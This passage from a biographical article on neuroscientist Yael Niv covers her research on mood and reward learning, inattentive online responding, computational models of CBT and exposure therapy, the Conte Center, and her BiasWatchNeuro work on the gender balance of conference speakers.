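To test the first half of this loop, Eldar and Niv gave 56 people a series of slot-machine games. Each game had three machines, which paid 25 cents with a probability of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, and the players had to learn which were better. After the first game, the players took part in a wheel-of-fortune draw, which the experimenters had rigged so that half of them won $7 and half lost $7. They then played two more games with new machines. Finally, they chose between machines from different games without seeing the outcomes, so they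 had to rely on what they had already learned.

On a scale from −5 to 5, the winners' mood rose by 0.38 on average and the losers' fell by 0.97. Participants also filled out a questionnaire about hypomanic traits, on which high scores go with unstable mood. High scorers who had won the draw preferred machines they encountered after it, while those who had lost preferred machines they encountered before it, even when the machines paid equally often. Low scorers showed no such bias. The draw didn't affect anyone's estimates of how often each machine paid, which suggests that it changed how good the rewards felt.

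The behavioural result was borderline (P = 0.05) both in the 30 people who only played the games and in the 26 who played in a brain scanner. The brain result was stronger (P < 0.005). In high scorers, the striatum responded more to the 25-cent rewards after a win than before it, and less after a loss. The fitted values of f also rose with the questionnaire score, but the correlation was only 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the differences between people.

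The experiment changed people's mood once and followed what happened next, and the effect had largely worn off by the third game. Nobody observed a full mood swing. The cycles of bipolar disorder usually take months, and Eldar and Niv said that only long-term studies of patients could show whether this loop drives them. *Misperceiving Momentum*, a later paper that applied the model to bipolar disorder, cites further support from a study of antidepressants. Carrillo, Benhamou and colleagues (2026) tested models of this type and found that the models tracked people's mood well and that the estimated effect of recent feedback on mood was reasonably stable over time.

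*Mood as Representation of Momentum*, a 2016 paper that Niv co-wrote, argues that mood can help people learn faster when rewards in general are getting better or worse, provided that it fades once their expectations have caught up. It also describes one way this can fail, in which someone who learns less from bad surprises than from good ones becomes too optimistic, is disappointed more often, and so ends up in a low mood.

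Niv then applied the model to patients. In a grant proposal to the National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), reproduced on Grantome as *A Computational Psychiatry Investigation of the effects of Mood on Reward Learning*, her group predicted that bipolar disorder and major depression would show different patterns of interaction between mood, learning and attention. Niv later told Princeton Alumni Weekly that strong mood reactivity, meaning a strong mutual influence between mood and experience, appeared in people with major depression, bipolar depression and no diagnosis. She said that self-reported symptoms predicted it but diagnosis did not. This fits her case against diagnostic categories, but it makes mood reactivity less promising as a way to tell the two disorders apart. The magazine gives no sample size or effect size, so the finding is hard to evaluate.

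### Careless answers that look like symptoms

Many researchers now recruit volunteers through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and some of these people click through questionnaires without reading them. In *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, a study from Niv's laboratory, Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023) showed that such careless answers can create a correlation between task behaviour and self-reported symptoms where none exists. A common view had been that careless answers only add noise, which a larger sample would average out.

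One of their questionnaires measured hypomania with seven questions, each scored from 0 to 3. Most people score low. Someone who answers at random scores 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 on average, and so looks unwell. If people who answer at random also play the task carelessly, the data will seem to show that hypomania impairs learning.

Zorowitz and colleagues gave 386 online volunteers a set of such questionnaires and then a fishing game. Players chose among three beaches. One yielded a fish 80% of the time and the others 20%, and the best beach changed every 15 turns. Each questionnaire included an "infrequency item", a question to which some answers are impossible or very unlikely, such as agreeing that one competed in the 1917 Summer Olympics.

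Twenty-two percent of the volunteers failed at least one of these items, while only 7% played the game no better than chance. Those who failed an item averaged 10.2 on the hypomania scale, almost exactly what random answers would give, compared with 3.9 for the rest. Excluding this careless group lowered the share of the sample above the clinical threshold for hypomania from 13% to 4%, close to the 5% found in the general population.

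In the full sample, scores for hypomania, depression and anxiety correlated with almost every measure of play. Removing people who played at chance, the most common check in the 49 earlier studies that Zorowitz and colleagues reviewed, made little difference. Removing people who failed the infrequency items eliminated many of the correlations, including those with depression. Removing the same number of people at random did not, so the smaller sample wasn't the reason. Larger samples also made false findings more common, unless very few people were careless, because a larger sample makes an estimate more precise without removing its bias.

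A second study, with 393 people and a harder task, again produced false correlations, but this time excluding people who played poorly was enough to eliminate the correlations. How much harm careless answers do therefore depends on the task, and Zorowitz and colleagues could not say in advance when checking task performance alone would be enough.

Depression may make people inattentive, so these checks could exclude the people a study is about. Zorowitz and colleagues examined this possibility in volunteers recruited through the CCNP. Patients with depression failed a check in 10 of 45 sessions (22%), and healthy volunteers in 6 of 20 (30%). The samples are too small to settle the matter, but they show no sign that the checks disproportionately exclude depressed people.

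Their main remedy is to put infrequency items in the questionnaires, then either exclude people who fail them or show that the result holds without those people. They advise against the more common check that tells people which answer to select, because experienced online workers recognise it. They also recommend fair pay and less tiring experiments. They suggest avoiding correlational studies of online samples for disorders that make questionnaires hard to complete, such as severe attention deficit disorder or acute mania.

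The problem extends beyond the tasks they studied. In *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*, Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026) found that the way people fill in questionnaires may largely explain reported links between psychiatric traits and confidence in one's own judgements.

### Why fear comes back after therapy

Niv's clinical training shows most clearly in her work on how therapy changes people. She was senior author of *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (Berwian, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2025), in which she and her colleagues treat therapy as a form of learning and try to work out what the client learns. Isabel Berwian was a postdoctoral researcher in Niv's laboratory.

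In exposure therapy, a client repeatedly faces something frightening in safe conditions until the fear subsides. It helps many people, but the fear often returns. The proposed explanation, which Gershman, Blei and Niv gave for rats, is that the client may create a new "safe" cause and leave the old "dangerous" one unchanged, so the fear drops quickly but can come back. A client who instead updates the old cause, for example by learning that dogs in general are less dangerous than expected, loses the fear slowly but permanently.

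Berwian and colleagues give the example of someone who fears other people after being bullied. In an exercise near the clinic, this person meets a friendly stranger. If the person attributes the friendliness to the location, strangers elsewhere will be as frightening as before. A quick loss of fear is therefore a poor sign of lasting recovery.

In an influential approach, the psychologist Michelle Craske and her colleagues try to make the gap between what the client fears and what happens as large as possible. On the latent-cause account, smaller surprises might be better, because they could change the old cause instead of creating a new one. But if therapy does create a safe cause, the latent-cause account leads to the same advice as Craske's approach, that the client should practise in many different places so that the new learning applies widely.

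Berwian and colleagues also suggest matching the method to the client. A client who readily creates new causes would need this varied practice, while one who tends to update old causes might do better in a situation similar to the one where the fear began.

Most of this is conjecture. Experiments provide evidence that the size of a surprise affects whether people and animals infer a new cause, and the experiments on gradual extinction fit the idea of smaller surprises. But Berwian and colleagues have not shown that smaller surprises prevent relapse in patients, and they say therapists should not adopt the changes yet.

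They did test a related idea in a laboratory imitation of exposure therapy. Volunteers saw a picture and heard a scream after it half of the time, then saw the picture without any screams, and saw it again after a break of about 15 minutes. Some expected the scream again after the break and others didn't. In the model that Berwian and colleagues fitted to these predictions, those who expected it held on to bad memories more strongly than to neutral ones. The task shows that people differ in how fear returns, but the model suggests that the reason is selective memory, which is different from a tendency to create new causes. It is not yet known whether either tendency predicts relapse after real therapy.

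The paper also covers cognitive restructuring, the part of CBT in which clients challenge their negative thoughts. Someone who fears being fired for a mistake might list the evidence that the boss is forgiving. In the terms of Niv's doctoral work, this changes the model-based controller, which works out the consequences of an action. The model-free controller relies on stored values, which may still make admitting the mistake seem dangerous, and it tends to take over under stress. Berwian and colleagues suggest that clients vividly imagine the conversation with the boss, on the hypothesis that imagined experience can retrain the stored values.

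### A trial to match people with treatments

Up to half of the people who receive CBT improve only partly or hardly at all, and clinical guidelines give little help in choosing between its forms. In *Protocol for a randomized trial*, Ding, Chiu and colleagues (2026), including Niv and Berwian, describe a trial that tests whether the way people learn can guide that choice. The trial began enrolling on 23 January 2024 and aims for at least 1,500 adults in the United States, about 95% of them with at least mild symptoms of depression.

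Participants first fill in questionnaires and do six learning and decision tasks. A computer then assigns them at random to one of two five-week courses on e-couch, an online self-help program. Both groups spend the first week learning about depression. One then does behavioural activation, planning enjoyable activities and later more exercise, while the other does cognitive restructuring. The researchers measure symptoms about a week after the course ends, and again 6, 18 and 42 weeks after that.

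Ding and colleagues expect behavioural activation to work through trial and error. It should therefore help most when people expect too little pleasure or too much effort from activities they would enjoy. Cognitive restructuring should help people whose feelings and habits change when their explicit beliefs do. People who learn flexibly should do better with both treatments.

The trial's main outcome is how well the models predict improvement in people whose data were not used to build them, rather than which course is better on average. The researchers randomly assign two-thirds of the participants to a training set and the rest to a test set. They build their models on the training set and publicly register the exact analysis before opening the test set. This guards against the common error of fitting a model to chance patterns and then reporting how well it fits. The depression questionnaire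 also contains an attention check, as Zorowitz and colleagues advise.

The results will leave some ambiguity. Both groups receive treatment, so a model that predicts who improves on both courses may partly be identifying people who would have recovered anyway. Comparing the courses avoids this problem, but two of the four weeks specific to the behavioural course are about physical activity, which could lift mood in ways other than correcting what people expect from rewards.

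Earlier work by members of the group suggests that tasks can add information. Behaviour in a task about effort improved predictions of later depression, in new people and at a second site, where standard clinical measures had failed. The protocol, which *Frontiers in Psychiatry* accepted in February 2026 and published in April, reports no treatment results.

### The Conte Center

Niv's largest psychiatric project studies whether latent-cause inference differs in people with mental illness. In August 2024 the NIMH funded a Conte Center on the subject, with Niv as director and ten faculty members from Princeton and Rutgers. Rutgers Health's *Rutgers and Princeton Receive a $16 Million Grant* gives the award as $16 million over five years. NIH RePORTER's *Conte Center*, the government's record of the grant, lists $3,225,980 for the first year and an end date of 31 July 2029.

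The centre has four projects:

- Niv, Nathaniel Daw and Andrew Westbrook are measuring how people differ in latent-cause inference, how this relates to their symptoms, and which brain circuits create and reuse causes.
- Konova and David Zald are testing whether compulsive disorders, including obsessive-compulsive disorder and drug misuse, come from splitting experience into too many causes.
- Niv, Kenneth Norman and Avram Holmes are studying how latent-cause inference interacts with memory, and how this goes wrong in anxiety.
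- Gary Aston-Jones and Ilana Witten are recording from neurons in rats and altering the action of orexin, a signalling molecule, in the amygdala, a region involved in fear.

A person with a compulsion to check locks, for example, may treat each locked door as a new situation and so get little reassurance from all the times the lock held before. In anxiety, the opposite could happen, with a person attributing far too many situations to one frightening cause.

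The team also wants the NIMH to add latent-cause inference to its Research Domain Criteria, a framework for studying mental illness through basic processes instead of diagnoses. To be added, the process would have to be measurable in individuals and consistently related to symptoms. Members of Niv's laboratory had begun to look for such links before the grant. The lab lists a 2022 conference talk by Niv's doctoral student Dan-Mircea Mirea on how differences in latent-cause inference relate to symptoms found across diagnoses, and a 2023 poster by Oded Bein on how people with anxiety or schizophrenia-like traits divide experience into events. The NIH record and the Rutgers announcement describe the centre's plans but report no findings.

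## Her public positions on research and academic life

### The case for studying behaviour

Much of Niv's work relies on behaviour rather than brain recordings, from the theory of how fast a rat should press a lever to the trial of online therapy. In *The primacy of behavioral research for understanding the brain* (2021), she argues that purely behavioural research is essential to neuroscience. She thinks some funding bodies and journals are wrong to prize neural data and treat behaviour as secondary.

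Niv says that behaviour often gives better evidence of what the brain does than neural measurements do. She also says that a well-designed behavioural experiment can tell researchers more about how the brain does it, and rule out more models, than many difficult and very expensive neural studies.

In some experiments, rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. A neuron that fires before each press would be consistent with both model-based and model-free control, but researchers can distinguish the two from the rats' choices. They can't locate either controller in the brain from those choices alone.

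Behavioural data can also show that neural data were misinterpreted. When interpreting dopamine recordings, Wilson, Niv and their colleagues assumed that trained rats knew the structure of the odour task, but the choices of other rats later showed that most did not.

Niv had made the case more strongly in a 2020 chapter, *On the primacy of behavioral research for understanding the brain*, which concludes that "behavioral, not neuroscientific, research" is essential. The 2021 version drops the contrast. She wrote the chapter for a book of opposing essays, which may explain its wording.

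Others had made a similar case before her. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), John Krakauer and colleagues argued that researchers should usually analyse a behaviour in detail before looking for its neural basis. They said that behavioural work provides understanding, while interventions on neurons test causes. Four years earlier, the US government had launched the BRAIN Initiative, a $115 million plan to develop better tools for recording and manipulating neurons. Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, replied that the missing piece was the ability to record whole neural circuits, according to Pocket's *How brain scientists forgot that brains have owners*.

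György Buzsáki, a neuroscientist at New York University, raises a deeper objection. He was not replying to Niv, but his argument challenges her first question, what the brain does, because researchers need words such as "memory" and "attention" to ask it. Buzsáki (2020), in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, points out that these words come from everyday speech and may not match any parts or processes in the brain. They also invite circular explanations, in which we remember because we have memory and have memory because we remember. He would study the brain's mechanisms first and derive the concepts from them. Even a careful behavioural experiment on "attention" will be flawed if the concept is wrong.

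Poeppel and Adolfi (2020), in *Against the Epistemological Primacy of the Hardware*, reply that Buzsáki is too pessimistic about connecting psychology with the brain, and reject a research programme led by the brain's hardware. Niv's models also escape part of his criticism, because a researcher can calculate a reward prediction error for every trial and test whether it matches the data. Her work on mood and attention is more open to his criticism, because the modeller starts with an everyday word and chooses an equation for it.

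Much larger recordings have since given both sides some support. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (2025), more than half of the recorded neurons in most brain regions responded to some aspect of the task, which no behavioural experiment could have shown. But the task explained only a limited part of individual neurons' activity, most of which may reflect stray movements or other processes unrelated to the task's timing.

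The 2025 review *Neuroscience of Behavior* concludes that neither approach is enough alone, and that behavioural models lack depth if they leave out the brain. For example, lever-pressing experiments can test the formula for the best pace in Niv's own theory of tonic dopamine, but they can't show whether dopamine represents the reward rate. The review is compatible with her 2021 conclusion, since behavioural research can be essential without being sufficient.

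### Why a computation is worth performing

Niv describes her laboratory as particularly interested in normative explanations of behaviour, which concern why the brain uses the algorithms it does and "in what sense, if at all, these are optimal".

Researchers who build a detailed simulation of brain tissue start with the biology rather than its purpose. They give each simulated neuron realistic electrical properties and connections, then run the simulation to see what it does. A good enough simulation might slow down when they removed its dopamine, as a real rat does, but they would still have to work out what purpose the dopamine had served.

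Niv's theory of response speed, by contrast, doesn't model neurons. It explains why a hungry rat should groom faster, but not how neurons could track the average reward rate.

A normative explanation of an animal's behavior doesn't have to treat every habit as useful. Niv's simulated bees, for example, avoided risk only as a side effect of learning fast.

A modeller who is free to choose an animal's goals and costs can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Niv's formula for the best delay, √(C/R), assumes that the cost of effort is C/τ, where τ is the delay and R the average reward rate. If the cost were C/τ² instead, the best delay would be the cube root of 2C/R, and quadrupling the reward rate would cut the delay to about 63% of its original length rather than to half. Both versions predict that animals act faster in richer environments, so evidence that they do can't show that the exact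 formula is right. A normative model gains more support when its assumptions are fixed in advance and correctly predict the results of a new experiment.

### BiasWatchNeuro

In 2015 Niv and other neuroscientists launched BiasWatchNeuro, a website that tracks the share of women among invited speakers at neuroscience conferences. In the interview *Questions for Yael Niv*, Griswold (2016) describes the founders as Niv and about 20 other women. The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP reports a group of 80, mostly women, in six countries.

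The site compares each line-up with a base rate, an estimate of the share of women in the field. For neuroscience as a whole, the group used 24%, the share of women among neuroscience faculty at top US universities. For narrower subjects, they counted women on the attendance lists of important meetings or among scientists with relevant grants from the US National Institutes of Health.

A conference gets a rating of zero if its share of women is more than two standard deviations below the base rate. Hoy, Fitzgibbon and Brem (2021), in *Lessons from an initiative to address gender bias*, describe one such conference, on brain stimulation, held in Barcelona in March 2017. All ten invited speakers were men, and the base rate for women was 34%.

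If the organisers had drawn ten names at random from the field, they would have picked 10 × 0.34 = 3.4 women on average, with a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.34 × 0.66), or about 1.5. A line-up with no women is 3.4/1.5, or about 2.3, standard deviations below that average. The probability of drawing one at random is 0.66¹⁰, or about 1.6%.

The same calculation gives these results for Barcelona and three other meetings, using the 34% figure for both brain stimulation conferences:

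| Meeting | Invited speakers | Women | Base rate | Women expected | Standard deviations below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain stimulation, Singapore, 2015 | 39 | 2 | 34% | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Memory mechanisms, 2016 | 17 | 2 | 42% | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| Brain stimulation, Barcelona, 2017 | 10 | 0 | 34% | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Large neuroscience data sets, 2016 | 14 | 0 | 20% | 2.8 | 1.9 |

The meeting on large data sets also had no women, but by this calculation it would narrowly avoid a zero, because its field has so few women that a random draw would include none about 4% of the time. Small meetings are also hard to judge, since a single woman in Barcelona would have reduced the gap there to 1.6 standard deviations. One line-up is therefore limited evidence of bias, and the pattern across many conferences matters more.

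Press coverage in 2016 was favourable and included a call for other disciplines to set up similar sites. Pesquisa FAPESP reported that publishing the figures had begun to have positive effects. It cited Cosyne, the main annual meeting in computational and systems neuroscience, where almost 40% of speakers that year were women.

### Niv's diagnosis and remedy

Niv thinks the proper share of women is 50%, because about half the population is female and she would expect an even split without bias. The site's standard is lower, requiring only that line-ups match the current proportion of women in the field. She told Griswold that women's share of prizes, conference invitations and departmental seminars was below even the 24% figure.

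She thinks the bias is mostly unintentional. When she points out that a conference had no women, people often reply that they hadn't noticed, and she believes them. In her experience, organisers call a woman "still junior" or her work not rigorous enough, but don't say this of men in the same position. Fewer invitations hold back a woman's career, because the scientists who review her papers and grant proposals are less likely to have heard her speak.

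Niv says organisers should count the women in their line-up, compare their share with that in the field and, if it is lower, add some women and remove some men. She expects unconscious attitudes to change much more slowly than line-ups can.

Some researchers object that organisers should choose speakers on merit. Two scientists argued this in reply to Kate Hoy's letter about the brain stimulation conferences. Mark Hinder and colleagues answered them with data on the most cited articles in the journal *Brain Stimulation* from 2014 to 2016. Women were first author on 44% of these articles and senior author on 26%, so organisers clearly had women to invite.

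The choice of base rate still matters. If conferences invite mainly senior scientists, 26% may be fairer than 34%. An all-male line-up of ten would then be 1.9 standard deviations below the expected number of women, and Barcelona would not have received its zero. Counting students would raise the base rate. In 2016–17, women were 57% of applicants to US neuroscience PhD programmes but only 30% of the programmes' faculty.

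Citations are also a biased measure. Vallence, Hinder and Fujiyama (2019), in *Data-driven selection of conference speakers based on scientific impact*, made lists of potential speakers from the 100 most cited recent papers in leading neuroscience journals. Women were 32% of the first authors and 21% of the last authors, and their work had about as much impact as the men's. But the lists included only people with highly cited papers, so this is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Vallence and her colleagues acknowledge that bias affects who gets published and cited. A base rate drawn from any such count may therefore reflect the unfairness that the site is trying to expose, which is a reason to treat it as a minimum, as Niv does.

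### Whether line-ups have changed

The share of women among invited speakers has risen at several conferences. The main European meeting in computational neuroscience had one female invited speaker in 2015, and 42% of its invited speakers were women in 2016. The international brain stimulation conference had four women among 11 plenary speakers in 2019 and five among 12 in 2021. Hoy and colleagues also cite an analysis by the journalist Holly Else, in which women's share at the neuroscience meetings she studied rose from 24% in 2011 to 42% in 2019.

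Else looked at only nine major conferences across five fields. Humboldt University of Berlin notes in a summary of her article that a conference can reach an even split one year and return to a mostly male line-up the next. Vallence and colleagues used BiasWatchNeuro's data on about 400 conferences between 2014 and 2018 and found that women made up 27% of invited speakers, a lower figure than Else's.

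That average is slightly above 24%, which seems to conflict with Niv's claim that women consistently fall below the base rate. But women could still fall below the base rate in subjects with more women, such as memory research, and a few balanced conferences could offset many male-dominated ones in the average.

It is also unclear how much of the change is due to the website. Cosyne had improved after several years of complaints. In brain stimulation, the effect of public criticism is easier to trace. After the Barcelona line-up, the organisers of a European conference in Munich adopted a speaker policy, published a gender score and reached 40% women. Organisers in Carolina responded to the same line-up by inviting 10 women and 11 men. But Hoy's letter and protests by attendees at the Barcelona conference also added to the pressure.

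Balancing speaker lists by gender puts a burden on the women invited. By 2020 half of Cosyne's invited speakers were women, although women made up under 20% of attendees. In the Simons Foundation's *Addressing Gender and Institutional Bias at Cosyne* (2020), the programme chairs, Anne-Marie Oswald and Srdjan Ostojic, said the pool of potential speakers was shrinking. Many women decline because they already travel to so many meetings. Cosyne also bars speakers from returning for ten years, so a woman who accepts early in her career may miss the chance to speak at its height.

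Most of Cosyne's programme comes from abstracts that researchers submit, and there the chairs tested another remedy, hiding authors' names from reviewers. Each abstract received four reviews, two of them by people who didn't know the names. When reviewers knew the names, women got significantly lower scores than men. Hiding the names raised the scores of female first authors, but not by a statistically significant amount, and had no effect on the scores of female last authors. It did help students and authors from mid-ranked universities.

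The result gives little support to the idea that reviewers' unconscious bias is the main cause, because hiding the names should have closed most of the gap if reviewers had marked women down mainly for having a woman's name. Ostojic suggested that men may describe their own work in more positive terms. The chairs still used a remedy much like Niv's, accepting more posters by women until the acceptance rates were equal.

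### Speaking out before tenure

Niv also co-founded NeuroTeam, a mailing list through which faculty members support one another. According to WashU, when Niv was a junior professor, someone advised her not to make enemies before she had tenure, but she had already made some by calling out gender bias. She attributes this to Israeli outspokenness and a strong sense of justice.

Niv told Griswold that at a conference early in her career, she wrote down a question before asking it so that it wouldn't sound aggressive. The question began by saying that she might have misunderstood the speaker. Some colleagues told her afterwards that it had sounded aggressive anyway, but that this was her usual approach. Niv thinks people would have heard the same words differently if a man had said them.

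Her activism extends beyond universities. After the 2016 US election she co-founded the Princeton Progressive Action Group, and by 2022 she was also president of the Good Government Coalition of New Jersey. She has made no known public statement on the risks or alignment of artificial intelligence.
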